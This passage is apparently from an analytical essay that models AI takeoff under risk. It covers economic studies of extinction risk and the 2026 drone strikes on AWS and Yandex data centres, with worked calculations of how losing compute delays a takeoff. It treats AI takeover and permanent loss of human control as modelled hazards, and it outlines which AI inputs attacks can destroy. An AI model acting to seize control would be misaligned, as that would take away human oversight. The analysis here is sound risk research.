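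The fixed growth path also excludes an interruption hazard. In *GATE*, the planner chooses how many chips to buy and pays more to expand quickly, which would help to model recovery after a loss. To model both kinds of hazard, a forecaster would need Gan's treatment of catastrophe and something like GATE's treatment of investment.

### Growth, spending and adoption under risk

Other economists ask how much risk society should accept for the benefits of AI. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner also separate state hazard from step hazard in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026). According to Gan, they show that faster technological development can lower total risk when standing still is not safe. Suppose a level of technology carries a state hazard of 1 percent a year. Moving past it after 20 years instead of 50 reduces the cumulative hazard at that level from 0.5 to 0.2. The gain is lost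 if the next level is just as dangerous and society stays there.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity and study how fast it advances. In Gan's model, labs can also change the direction of technology by moving compute from capability to safety. The two approaches can therefore lead to different advice even if both use the same state and step hazards.

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers when AI progress should stop. He turns to safety spending in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The right amount depends on how far spending lowers the probability of extinction. If spending 1 percent of a year's output lowered it by 0.1 percentage points, the spending would be worthwhile as long as society valued its future at more than ten years' output. If it lowered the probability by only 0.001 percentage points,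 the future would have to be worth more than a thousand years' output. The effectiveness of safety spending is the same unknown that Gan represents by σ.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares human welfare in several futures. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability of human extinction, usually within this century. In the best future, AI does all the work and serves human interests. In the others, AI takes over with goals that conflict with ours, and humanity dies out immediately or after a delay. A random event or a new AI ability could end the delay. A late extinction resembles a climate tipping point with a long transition time, because the takeover is already irreversible when the worst damage arrives.

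Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small probability of extinction. If the risk cannot be reduced to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop such AI at all. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would add to the danger. They also assume that energy and other hardware never limit growth, so growth is never interrupted in their scenarios.

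The preference for stopping depends on how much people value extreme wealth. Suppose that a year of life today is worth 4 units of well-being, and that no amount of wealth can raise this above 5. Even unlimited wealth would then justify a one-time extinction risk of at most 20 percent, since 80 percent of 5 is 4. If well-being instead grows with the logarithm of consumption, a hundredfold increase in consumption raises it from 4 to 8.6 and justifies a risk of up to 53 percent. In this case, enough growth would make almost any risk short of certainty acceptable. Growiec and Prettner consider a limit on well-being more realistic, but find that the planner would pay a lot for safety with or without one.

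In these welfare comparisons, the planner knows the probabilities. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), instead study a society that learns about a technology's risks over time. Gan summarises their result as a case for gradual adoption. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology in limited use has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous and that, if it is, disasters occur at a rate of 10 percent a year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 27 percent. Society can then expand its use with more confidence, whereas immediate full adoption would have exposed everyone while the danger was still poorly understood.

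The advice changes if people learn mainly by using the technology. Joshua Gans (2025) finds that this kind of learning generally favours faster adoption, because people learn little by waiting. In Gan's equation for safety knowledge, a lab learns both from dedicated research and from the models it has deployed. But the lab learns from a deployed model at the same rate however many customers use it, so Gan's regulator never has to expand use to learn.

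## Recorded disruptions and scenario studies: how fast compute and research capacity can be lost

In Gan's takeoff model, compute grows without interruption, but in 2026 drones damaged commercial data centres in two wars. To model such events, a forecaster needs a hazard rate, the share of compute lost, the speed of the loss and the time to recover. The recorded cases give rough values for the last three but much less information about the hazard rate.

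### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three "availability zones", set some distance apart so that one can take over if another fails. This design protects against a fire or a power cut, but not against an attack on several zones at once.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites from 1 March. Goel (2026) reports in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* that drones struck two of the three AWS zones in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A drone that landed near a site in Bahrain damaged one zone there. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that a second Bahraini zone failed in April, which took AWS's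 whole Bahrain region offline.

AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the recovery time. On the first day it expected to reconnect the damaged zone within "several hours", as quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. A day later the estimate was at least a day, according to Alkira's customer status page, *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). By 30 April it was several months, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations*. In September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It gave no date for restoring full service and promised the next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

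The losses were severe locally but probably small for Amazon as a whole. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports 39 AWS regions worldwide, and most customers in the two damaged regions moved their work elsewhere. Regions differ in size, so the number of regions is only a rough guide to the share of compute.

### Yandex's supercomputers

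Yandex, a Russian technology company, runs a large cloud service and trains its own language models. Ukrainian drones hit its data centres in Sasovo on 8 October 2026, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely, and several modules failed in Kaluga. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) puts the three sites' combined capacity at about 115 megawatts. It counts six Yandex data centres in total, while *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (bdnews24, 2026) counts five.

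Yandex trains AI models on three supercomputers, which were all in Sasovo and Vladimir. Their peak speeds, listed in TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026), add up to about 70 petaflops, or 70 million billion calculations a second. Yandex lost the use of all three within four days.

The cloud service recovered faster than outsiders expected. On 23 October, Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) cited experts who thought restoring the infrastructure could take months or years. Yandex said its key cloud services were running again that same day, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). It declared the emergency over on 18 November, six weeks after the first strike. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после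 атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that Yandex's engineers opened a replacement zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months.

Accounts of the damage to the supercomputers conflict. On 26 October Yandex said that all three were unharmed and had been moved to safer locations, but its statement, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026), implies that they were not yet back online. According to an investigation by the outlet T-invariant, relayed in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), soot from the fires got into the server racks through Yandex's outside-air cooling and caused short circuits. T-invariant reported that cleaning could take up to half a year and that replacing the damaged Nvidia chips would take years because of sanctions.

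Yandex has a reason to play down the damage, and a Ukrainian outlet to exaggerate it. Both accounts are compatible with a training stoppage of more than two weeks. If Yandex is right, the chips survived and the company lost only time, but if T-invariant is right, it lost part of its compute for years. Recording the event as a "100 percent loss" would obscure this difference.

Early estimates were therefore too short in the Gulf and, at least for the cloud service, too long in Russia. One likely reason is that Yandex had other data centres in Russia and could not easily move its customers abroad, so it had to rebuild quickly, whereas Amazon could move customers to other regions and had less reason to hurry repairs in a war zone.

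### An earthquake and a war over Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a long stoppage at its plants would affect every major AI developer. A magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck Taiwan on 21 January 2025. TSMC (2025) reported no structural damage, but it had to scrap some wafers, the silicon discs it cuts into chips. Normal production resumed within a few days, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025).

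TSMC estimated its loss from the January 2025 earthquake at about NT$5.3 billion after insurance and left its outlook for the year unchanged (Design-Reuse, *TSMC January 2025 financial report impact of earthquake*, 2025). The loss was 0.14 percent of its full-year revenue of NT$3,809 billion (TSMC, 2026).

The table compares the recorded cases.

| Case | Share lost | Speed of loss | Time to recover |
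|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in the UAE | Two of three zones | Days | Incomplete after six months |
| AWS in Bahrain | The whole region | One to two months | Incomplete after six months |
| Yandex's cloud | Two data centres and part of a third | Four days | 15 days for key services, six weeks in full |
| Yandex's AI supercomputers | All three | Four days | More than two weeks |
| TSMC's plants | Some unfinished wafers | Immediate | A few days |

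A war over Taiwan could do far more damage than the earthquake. Bloomberg Economics, in *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* (2024), estimated that a war would cost about 10 percent of world output and a blockade about 5 percent. These estimates cover lost chip supplies, disrupted trade and shocks to financial markets.

A shock that reduces world output need not reduce compute. A blockade, for example, would stop the supply of new chips but leave the installed ones running. Suppose compute normally doubles every six months and a blockade stops all growth for a year. At the end of the year, the world has a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have had. If growth then resumes at the old rate, compute stays one year behind its former path.

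If the war destroyed the plants, the delay would be longer, because a new plant takes years to build and equip. The scenario also gives no probability of war, so a modeller would have to take one from expert judgment, as climate modellers do for the collapse of an ice sheet.

### What an attack destroys and what survives

AI progress depends on several things that differ in how easily an attacker can destroy them and how quickly a developer can replace them.

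| Input | How it can fail | How a developer replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A strike or a fire crew cuts it within minutes | Hours or days if the equipment survives, months if it does not |
| Chips | Fire, soot and water ruin them | New purchases, which sanctions or shortages can delay for years |
| Chip plants | An attack, or a lack of power or materials, stops them | Days after a moderate earthquake, years after destruction |
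| Staff | People leave, or an attack injures or kills them | Hiring and training, which can take years for rare skills |
| Algorithms and model weights | All copies disappear at once | Almost immediately from a surviving copy |

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are stored as files, so what happened to ordinary data in the 2026 attacks is a useful guide to how easily weights could be lost. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. Yandex blamed the permanent loss of the rest on damaged equipment and on customers who kept no backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. A developer that keeps copies of its weights in several places would be very unlikely to lose them all.

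Algorithms are even harder to destroy, because researchers remember them and many appear in published papers. An attack on data centres would therefore slow later progress but leave existing capability largely intact, like the recoverable capital losses in climate theory. The main exception is a training run in progress, which would lose any unsaved work.

Unlike physical damage, a halt ordered by a company or government leaves all of these inputs in place. Training can restart as soon as the order ends, and the developer may have more chips by then. But if the halt was ordered because the AI models behaved dangerously, nobody can know in advance how long the problem will take to solve, and the interruption hazard also depends on what the models can do.

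### How much slower compute growth delays AI

To estimate how long a loss of compute would delay AI progress, a forecaster needs a model of how capability depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) provide one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by the "time horizon", a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI system with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

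They assume that the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here λ measures how strongly research responds to compute, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find sooner. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The growth of the time horizon is then

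growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent and the algorithms stay the same. Both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues test how time horizon depends on training compute in two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The relationship is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and they estimate its slope, γ, at about 0.45. At that slope, doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37 percent if the algorithms stay the same. The line flattens slightly for the largest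 models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider two families decisive evidence.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. A 50 percent time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone arrives seven years later than under the old trend. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

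When Whitfill and colleagues allow the returns to compute to decline, the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon rises from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to the model has a much smaller effect, with halved compute growth then cutting the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

The same model shows why a single loss matters less than slower growth. If an attack destroys a share x of all compute and growth then resumes at its old rate, progress eventually settles into a delay of

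delay = doubling time · log₂(1/(1 − x))

If compute doubles every six months, losing 10 percent of it delays growth by about one month, losing half by six months and losing 90 percent by 20 months. If the growth rate of compute halves instead, the delay increases by six months every year until growth recovers. After four years the delay reaches two years, the same as from losing about 94 percent of compute at once.

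These delays may not apply to a takeoff. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research labour does not limit progress, which excludes the feedback central to takeoff models, in which AI researchers speed up AI progress. If AI researchers could find better algorithms with few experiments, progress would depend less on new chips, and the delays could be shorter. They would not disappear, because a loss of compute would still reduce the number of AI researchers that a developer could run.

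### Does the risk of attack rise with AI capability?

In climate models, the hazard of tipping rises with temperature. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the danger of a state sabotaging a rival likewise rises with the rival's AI capability. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI has a reason to prevent it, whether by a cyberattack or a strike on the rival's data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

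If they are right, the interruption hazard depends more on the capability gap between rivals than on the level of capability. A country has less reason to attack a rival that advances alongside it than one that pulls far ahead. A takeoff model with a single world developer has no such gap, so it would need a second developer to represent this hazard.

The hazard may not rise steeply, for three reasons. Algorithmic progress is hard to observe from outside, so a rival may not know when to act. An attack may also gain little time, since destroying half of a country's compute delays it by only about six months under the formula above. And the attacker risks retaliation, perhaps from a nuclear power. But six months could be decisive in an 18-month takeoff, so the argument for a steep rise is strongest if takeoff is fast.

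The attacks of 2026 give it little direct support. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky called the strikes on Yandex a "tit-for-tat response" to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Iran attacked in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign. Neither attacker seems to have feared that its target was about to gain a decisive lead in AI.

But AI may have made these targets more attractive in other ways. An enemy is more likely to treat data centres as military targets as AI becomes more useful in war. In late March, Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies that it might attack, including large American technology firms. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and investors that support AI companies involved in military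 action.

AI data centres are also much larger than the sites hit in the Gulf. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* puts their cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so the five-gigawatt campus planned in the UAE would cost at least $250 billion. The three Yandex sites together had about 2 percent of that campus's planned capacity. A single successful attack on such a campus could therefore destroy far more compute than all the attacks of 2026.

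So far the attacks have changed plans for where to build more than they have slowed building. The UAE has considered spreading the campus across the country, and its officials have discussed underground data centres and drone defences. OpenAI had not signed a lease for its share of the campus by September, but construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite higher insurance costs.

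### From a few cases to a hazard rate

The simplest estimate of the rate divides the number of events by the years of observation. Two wars with attacks on commercial data centres in one year give an estimate of two a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 7.2. That interval is valid only if wars start independently and at a constant rate. A forecaster who starts counting because of an unusually eventful year will also overestimate the rate.

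The definition of the event matters more. All three of Yandex's supercomputers went offline, but the effect on the world's AI compute was probably negligible. Most takeoff models concern the leading developers or the world as a whole. World compute has still grown without interruption for about fifteen years, which at the usual 95 percent confidence level is compatible with any constant hazard up to 20 percent a year.

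The attacks also came in clusters. Drones hit five Russian data centres in eleven days, after Russian attacks had damaged at least six in Ukraine. One strike provoked the next, much as one tipping point raises the hazard of another in the later version of DSICE.

Clustering greatly increases the chance of a large loss. Suppose a company has ten data centres, each with a 3 percent chance of destruction in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing at least three in the same year is 0.3 percent. Now suppose the sites face no risk in peacetime, but there is a 5 percent chance of war that year and each site has a 60 percent chance of destruction in a war. Each site still faces a 3 percent risk overall, but the chance of losing at least three rises to 4.9 percent.

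A model of interruptions should therefore include war as a state of the world, with a separate hazard for attacks once war has begun. The 2026 cases can help estimate that hazard and recovery times, although most of the details come from companies and governments with a stake in how serious the damage appears. The chance that a war starts has to be estimated from other evidence, since the number of drone strikes in the Gulf and Russia can't be used to estimate the chance of a war involving Taiwan.

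## What carries over and what breaks: a worked calculation

Whitfill and colleagues' formula gives the long-run delay from a loss of compute, but a fast takeoff could end before that delay has fully built up. Gan's capability equation covers the shorter period. In his scenario, compute doubles every six months, research speed varies with the square root of compute, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. He assumes compute grows without interruption, but adding a loss to his equation and solving for the new end date takes a few lines.

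### How long a loss delays the takeoff

With research speed following the square root of compute, Gan's equation is dF/dt = φ(F)·√(xK), which rearranges to

dF/φ(F) = √(xK) dt

The left side depends only on capability, F. The takeoff therefore takes a fixed amount of research effort from start to end, no matter when the lab does the work. The factor φ, which represents better models speeding up research, drops out of the calculation once the length of the takeoff is given.

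Let one unit of effort be a month of research at the starting speed. Since compute doubles every six months, research speed doubles every 12, and by month t the lab has done

(12/ln 2) · (2^(t/12) − 1)

units of effort. That is 31.7 units over 18 months and 11.8 over the first nine, so 19.9 units remain at month 9.

Suppose that half of all compute disappears at month 9 and the rest resumes doubling every six months. Research then runs at √0.5, or 71 percent, of the speed it would otherwise have had. As 12/ln 2 is 17.3, the new end date T solves

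0.707 · 17.3 · (2^(T/12) − 2^(9/12)) = 19.9

The solution is T = 20.7, a delay of 2.7 months. If compute instead stays flat after the loss, the lab does 1.19 units a month, the remaining work takes 16.7 months, and the takeoff ends 7.7 months late. A 90 percent loss cuts research speed to 32 percent of what it would have been, so the delay is 10.9 months even if growth resumes.

| Event at month 9 | End of takeoff (month) | Delay (months) |
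|---|---|---|
| Half of compute disappears, growth resumes | 20.7 | 2.7 |
| No loss, but growth stops | 20.8 | 2.8 |
| Half of compute disappears, growth stops | 25.7 | 7.7 |
| 90 percent disappears, growth resumes | 28.9 | 10.9 |
| 90 percent disappears, growth stops | 46.3 | 28.3 |

Two of Gan's results confirm the method. Halving compute at month 0 gives a takeoff of 22.1 months, the same as halving the research share. For a 12-month pause at the start, with compute still growing, the same accounting of effort gives a final delay of 5.2 months, as Gan reports.

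Whitfill and colleagues' formula gives a six-month delay for losing half of compute. In the takeoff, the delay is less than half as long because the lab keeps the work of the first nine months and finishes before the full delay has built up. The delay therefore depends on when the loss happens, falling from 4.1 months for a loss at the start of the takeoff to 1.1 months for a loss at month 15.

### Why lost growth can cost more than lost chips

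If compute stops growing at month 9 but none is lost, the delay is 2.8 months, slightly longer than if half of it disappears and growth resumes. If half disappears and growth also stops, the delay is 7.7 months. This is more than the sum of the separate delays because the lab has to do all the remaining work with half the compute, and that stock never recovers.

The difference is much larger in a longer takeoff. Gan also considers a 36-month takeoff with the same growth in compute. Losing half of compute at month 9 adds 4.9 months if growth resumes, while an end to growth adds 38 months even if no chips are lost. A large enough loss can still outweigh a change in growth. In the 18-month takeoff, losing 90 percent of compute and then resuming growth causes a longer delay than losing half with no growth afterwards.

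The delays also depend on how strongly research responds to compute, which nobody knows well. The table shows the delays for two other exponents, each with the takeoff rescaled to last 18 months without a shock.

| Exponent on compute | Half disappears, growth resumes | Half disappears, growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.5 months | 3.2 months |
| 1/2 (Gan's value) | 2.7 months | 7.7 months |
| 1 | 4.3 months | 22.7 months |

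A lab could also protect its research by taking compute from customers. In Gan's scenario, research uses 50 percent of compute, safety work 5 percent and customers 45 percent. A lab that lost half of its chips and cut off its customers could give research 95 percent of what remained, almost as much compute as before. The delay would shrink from 2.7 months to less than a week if growth resumed, and from 7.7 months to 3.1 months if it did not. But the lab would lose its customer revenue, so it might not be able to keep this up for long, particularly if it needed the money to replace the chips.

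### DSICE's event in an 18-month takeoff

The default tipping event in DSICE reduces output by 10 percent over 50 years, or 0.2 percentage points a year, so the loss after 18 months is 0.3 percent. If compute shrank on that schedule from the first day of Gan's takeoff, the takeoff would end about seven hours late. If 10 percent of compute disappeared on the first day, the takeoff would end about 18 days late.

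Even the most severe combination in Lontzek and colleagues' main tests, a loss of 20 percent over five years, would reach only 6 percent by the end of the takeoff. Ice and forests change slowly for physical reasons that don't apply to data centres, where a strike can remove most of a site's capacity in minutes. A modeller could keep a transition time but would have to make it much shorter. Its exact length would then matter little, because losing half of compute over a month rather than instantly shortens the delay only from 2.7 to 2.6 months.

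The hazard rate in DSICE is no easier to reuse. At 2 °C above the temperature in 2000, it is 0.5 percent a year, or about 0.75 percent over 18 months. (The formula in the supplement gives about half that rate at 2 °C above the 1900 level.) This is a hundredth of the 75 percent chance of catastrophe that Gan uses, but the comparison doesn't show that either figure is wrong. The climate rate summarises beliefs about how ice sheets, currents and forests respond to each degree of warming, and degrees can't be converted into units of AI capability.

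Reusing hazard rates has caused errors even within climate economics. Lontzek and colleagues point out that Nordhaus's survey gave an average probability of 4.8 percent for a catastrophe at 3 °C of warming, but that Nordhaus and Boyer, in a later book, gave 0.6 percent for the same question and then doubled it. Kosugi adopted the resulting 1.2 percent as a default. Castelnuovo and colleagues assumed that the probability of catastrophe was below 0.1 percent in 2010–2020, citing a source that had given that figure for a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet over two centuries. These economists were borrowing from other climate research, whereas a forecaster who applied a rate from DSICE to AI would be changing the event as well as the period.

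### Climate models with abrupt losses

DSICE is an unfair example of how damage arrives, because in other climate models the whole loss comes at once. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, productivity falls by 10 or 20 percent at the moment of tipping. In other models that Lontzek and colleagues review, tipping instantly removes 30 percent of output or reduces welfare to its 1990 level. Slow damage is therefore a choice some modellers make and not a feature of the method. The equations for the hazard and for the planner's response work just as well with an immediate loss.

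The abrupt models simplify climate tipping by treating the loss as instant. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw say that a reversal of the Atlantic circulation may take a century and the disappearance of an ice sheet as long as three, and they call for research on how such delays affect policy. The loss from a strike on a data centre, however, would be close to instant.

A climate model with abrupt losses is therefore a better template for interruptions than DSICE, but only for the timing of the loss. Its hazard rate transfers no better than DSICE's. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw assume 2.5 percent a year at today's level of carbon, or 3.7 percent over 18 months, about five times the DSICE figure. Losses of the same size also have different effects. A 20 percent fall in productivity makes their economy permanently poorer, whereas losing 20 percent of compute at month 9 delays the takeoff by 0.8 months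 if growth resumes.

### Hazard and survival

The formula P = 1 − exp(−H) applies to any event with a hazard rate, in climate or elsewhere. Suppose the interruption hazard is again 5 percent a year, which gives a 7 percent chance of an interruption during an 18-month takeoff. If the first interruption removes half of compute at a random date and growth then resumes, the average delay is about 2.5 months in futures with an interruption and less than a week across all futures. Adding this hazard would hardly move a median forecast, but it would make late dates more likely.

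Tipping in DSICE is permanent. This suits a catastrophe, which ends the takeoff for the forecast's purposes, but not an interruption. After an interruption, the takeoff continues with less compute, the lab may recover, and a second interruption may follow. A model of interruptions therefore needs a positive probability of returning to normal, and it has to keep running the capability equation after the loss.

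The choice between state hazard and step hazard also carries over, and it determines whether one interruption makes another more likely. Suppose losing half of compute, with no further growth, extends the takeoff by 7.7 months. If interruptions are a state hazard of 5 percent per year, as earthquakes might be, the longer takeoff adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of another interruption. If they are a step hazard that comes from crossing new levels of capability, because each advance might provoke a rival or a regulator, the longer takeoff adds nothing to that chance.

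### Calibration from expert judgment

A forecaster can convert an expert's probability into a hazard rate as the DSICE modellers did, and the result has the same weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that experts put the chance of an interruption during an 18-month takeoff at 10 percent. The cumulative hazard is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, which is 0.59 percent a month if the hazard is constant.

If the hazard instead rises in proportion to capability, the calculation requires an equivalent of the climate survey's degree-years, which is capability summed over the months of the takeoff. On Gan's path, capability (F) is only 0.18 at month 9 and rises steeply near the end, and the sum is about 4.6 "capability-months". The monthly hazard is 0.105/4.6 times F, which rises from zero at the start to 2.3 percent at the end.

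| Form of the interruption hazard | Chance by month 9 | Chance by month 18 | Average delay if half of compute disappears and growth resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.1% | 10% | 2.5 months |
| Proportional to capability | 1.5% | 10% | 1.4 months |

The same expert answer fits both rows. A rising hazard puts most interruptions near the end, when little work remains, so each one causes a shorter delay. Lontzek and colleagues call their choice of form for the hazard agnostic and accept that some experts may have had a fixed threshold in mind. Asking experts for the chance of an interruption by several dates and several levels of capability would narrow the choice, although the answers would still be opinions.

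Experts would have to estimate every parameter for a loss of control over AI. For interruptions, they would mainly need to estimate the hazard rate, since the attacks of 2026 provide some evidence on losses and repair times.

### What cannot be undone

Irreversibility carries over fully when the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, as it is in Gan's model. Gan also assumes that the hazard ends with the takeoff, but this does not follow from irreversibility. In one variation, he lets state hazard continue after the takeoff and fade as safety knowledge grows.

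The loss of hardware is only partly irreversible, because a developer can replace chips and keeps any algorithms and trained models it has copied elsewhere. In the delay calculations, a loss therefore slows the growth of capability but never reduces capability itself. The calculations may still overstate the delay from lost hardware, because compute stays six months behind its former path forever when growth resumes at the old rate. If the developer instead replaced the missing half after six months, in addition to its normal growth, the delay would be 1.2 months instead of 2.7.

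In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, prevention is worth much less when what is lost can be rebuilt. With the same type of hazard function, the part of their carbon tax meant to lower the risk is about $52 per tonne of carbon dioxide when the event cuts productivity by 20 percent, and $2.50 when it destroys 20 percent of the capital stock. A planner who treated destroyed chips as a permanent loss would likewise spend too much on prevention.

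However, whether a loss counts as recoverable depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Losing a chip plant that takes three years to rebuild is a temporary loss over a planning horizon of centuries, but it is permanent in an 18-month takeoff and would stop or slow the growth of compute for the rest of the takeoff. In Polasky and colleagues' terms, losing chips is a partial collapse of the stock, while losing the plants is a change in dynamics.

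### One planner or several rivals

A single planner is a reasonable assumption for policy questions. Knowing what a fully coordinated world would do helps in estimating how much risk a year's pause could remove, or how much compute a government should hold in reserve. Actual labs will usually do worse, and the difference is the value of coordination.

For a forecast, the same assumption hides one of the most important effects of an interruption, which is that a rival may overtake the leader. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest competitor. Suppose the leader alone loses half of its compute at month 9, and the rival follows the leader's original path with a lag of four to eight months. If the leader's compute resumes growing, the leader finishes 2.7 months late and stays ahead. If its compute stays flat, the leader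 finishes 7.7 months late, and the rival overtakes it unless the lead was close to eight months.

A single-planner model of the whole world would not show the change in who is ahead, or how the rival might respond to a chance to take the lead. If the leader had a quarter of the world's compute, the world would lose an eighth of its compute, and the model, with continued growth, would show a delay of about two weeks. Gan represents the rival only by a limit on delay, which is enough to test a regulator's promises but not to forecast a race.

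### How a shock changes the later hazard

In DSICE, the hazard depends on temperature, which the tipping event changes little at first. A smaller economy emits less, but the carbon already in the air keeps the planet warm. In the long run, the event can lower or raise warming. When productivity falls by 20 percent in van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, economic activity shrinks, and long-run warming is 2.7 °C instead of the 3.3 °C that the planner, facing the linear hazard, would have allowed before the event. When the event instead raises the climate's sensitivity to carbon, warming increases from 3.7 to 4.8 °C, although there is slightly less carbon in the air.

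A loss of compute affects the hazard of an AI catastrophe much sooner. Progress slows at once, which lowers the step hazard, but the state hazard of the current model continues because capability does not fall. In Gan's scenario, the two kinds of hazard are equal at full speed, so losing half of compute at month 9 immediately lowers the total hazard by about 15 percent. The reduction then grows because the lab reaches the dangerous levels of capability later.

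The table applies Gan's hazard functions to that loss, with growth resuming afterwards. Each row uses hazards scaled, either by Gan or for this calculation, so that the chance of catastrophe without a shock is 75 percent.

| Outcome | No shock | Half of compute disappears at month 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability at month 18 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Hazard at month 18, per month | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| Chance of catastrophe by month 18 | 75% | 36% |
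| Chance by the end of the takeoff, if safety research works as assumed | 75% | 72% |
| The same, if the loss also slows safety research | 75% | 76% |
| The same, if safety research achieves nothing | 75% | 79% |

By month 18, the shock has halved the chance of catastrophe, mainly because the most dangerous part of the takeoff has not happened yet. By the time the lab finishes, at month 20.7, most of the reduction has disappeared. The shock therefore reduces the risk by a fixed date much more than it reduces the risk by a fixed level of capability.

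The last three rows differ because a slower takeoff adds state hazard but also leaves more time for safety research. Under Gan's assumptions about that research, the benefit of the extra time is slightly larger than the added hazard. But those assumptions make learning depend on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount, so destroying half of the chips does not slow it. If the half of safety learning that needs dedicated compute also slows, in proportion to the square root of the remaining compute, total learning is 15 percent slower and the shock raises the risk a little. If safety research achieves nothing, the extra time only increases the risk.

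These differences of a few percentage points are small compared with the uncertainty in the 75 percent figure, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The calculation also leaves out how people react. A lab that has lost half of its chips might cut safety work first, and a government that suspects sabotage might order the lab to hurry. But a serious attack could also persuade several countries to slow down.

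A forecaster therefore has to restart the model from the date of the loss, with less compute, the same capability and whatever safety knowledge the lab has by then, and recalculate the later hazard along the new path. It is not enough to estimate the chance of an interruption and subtract some risk for the delay while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.
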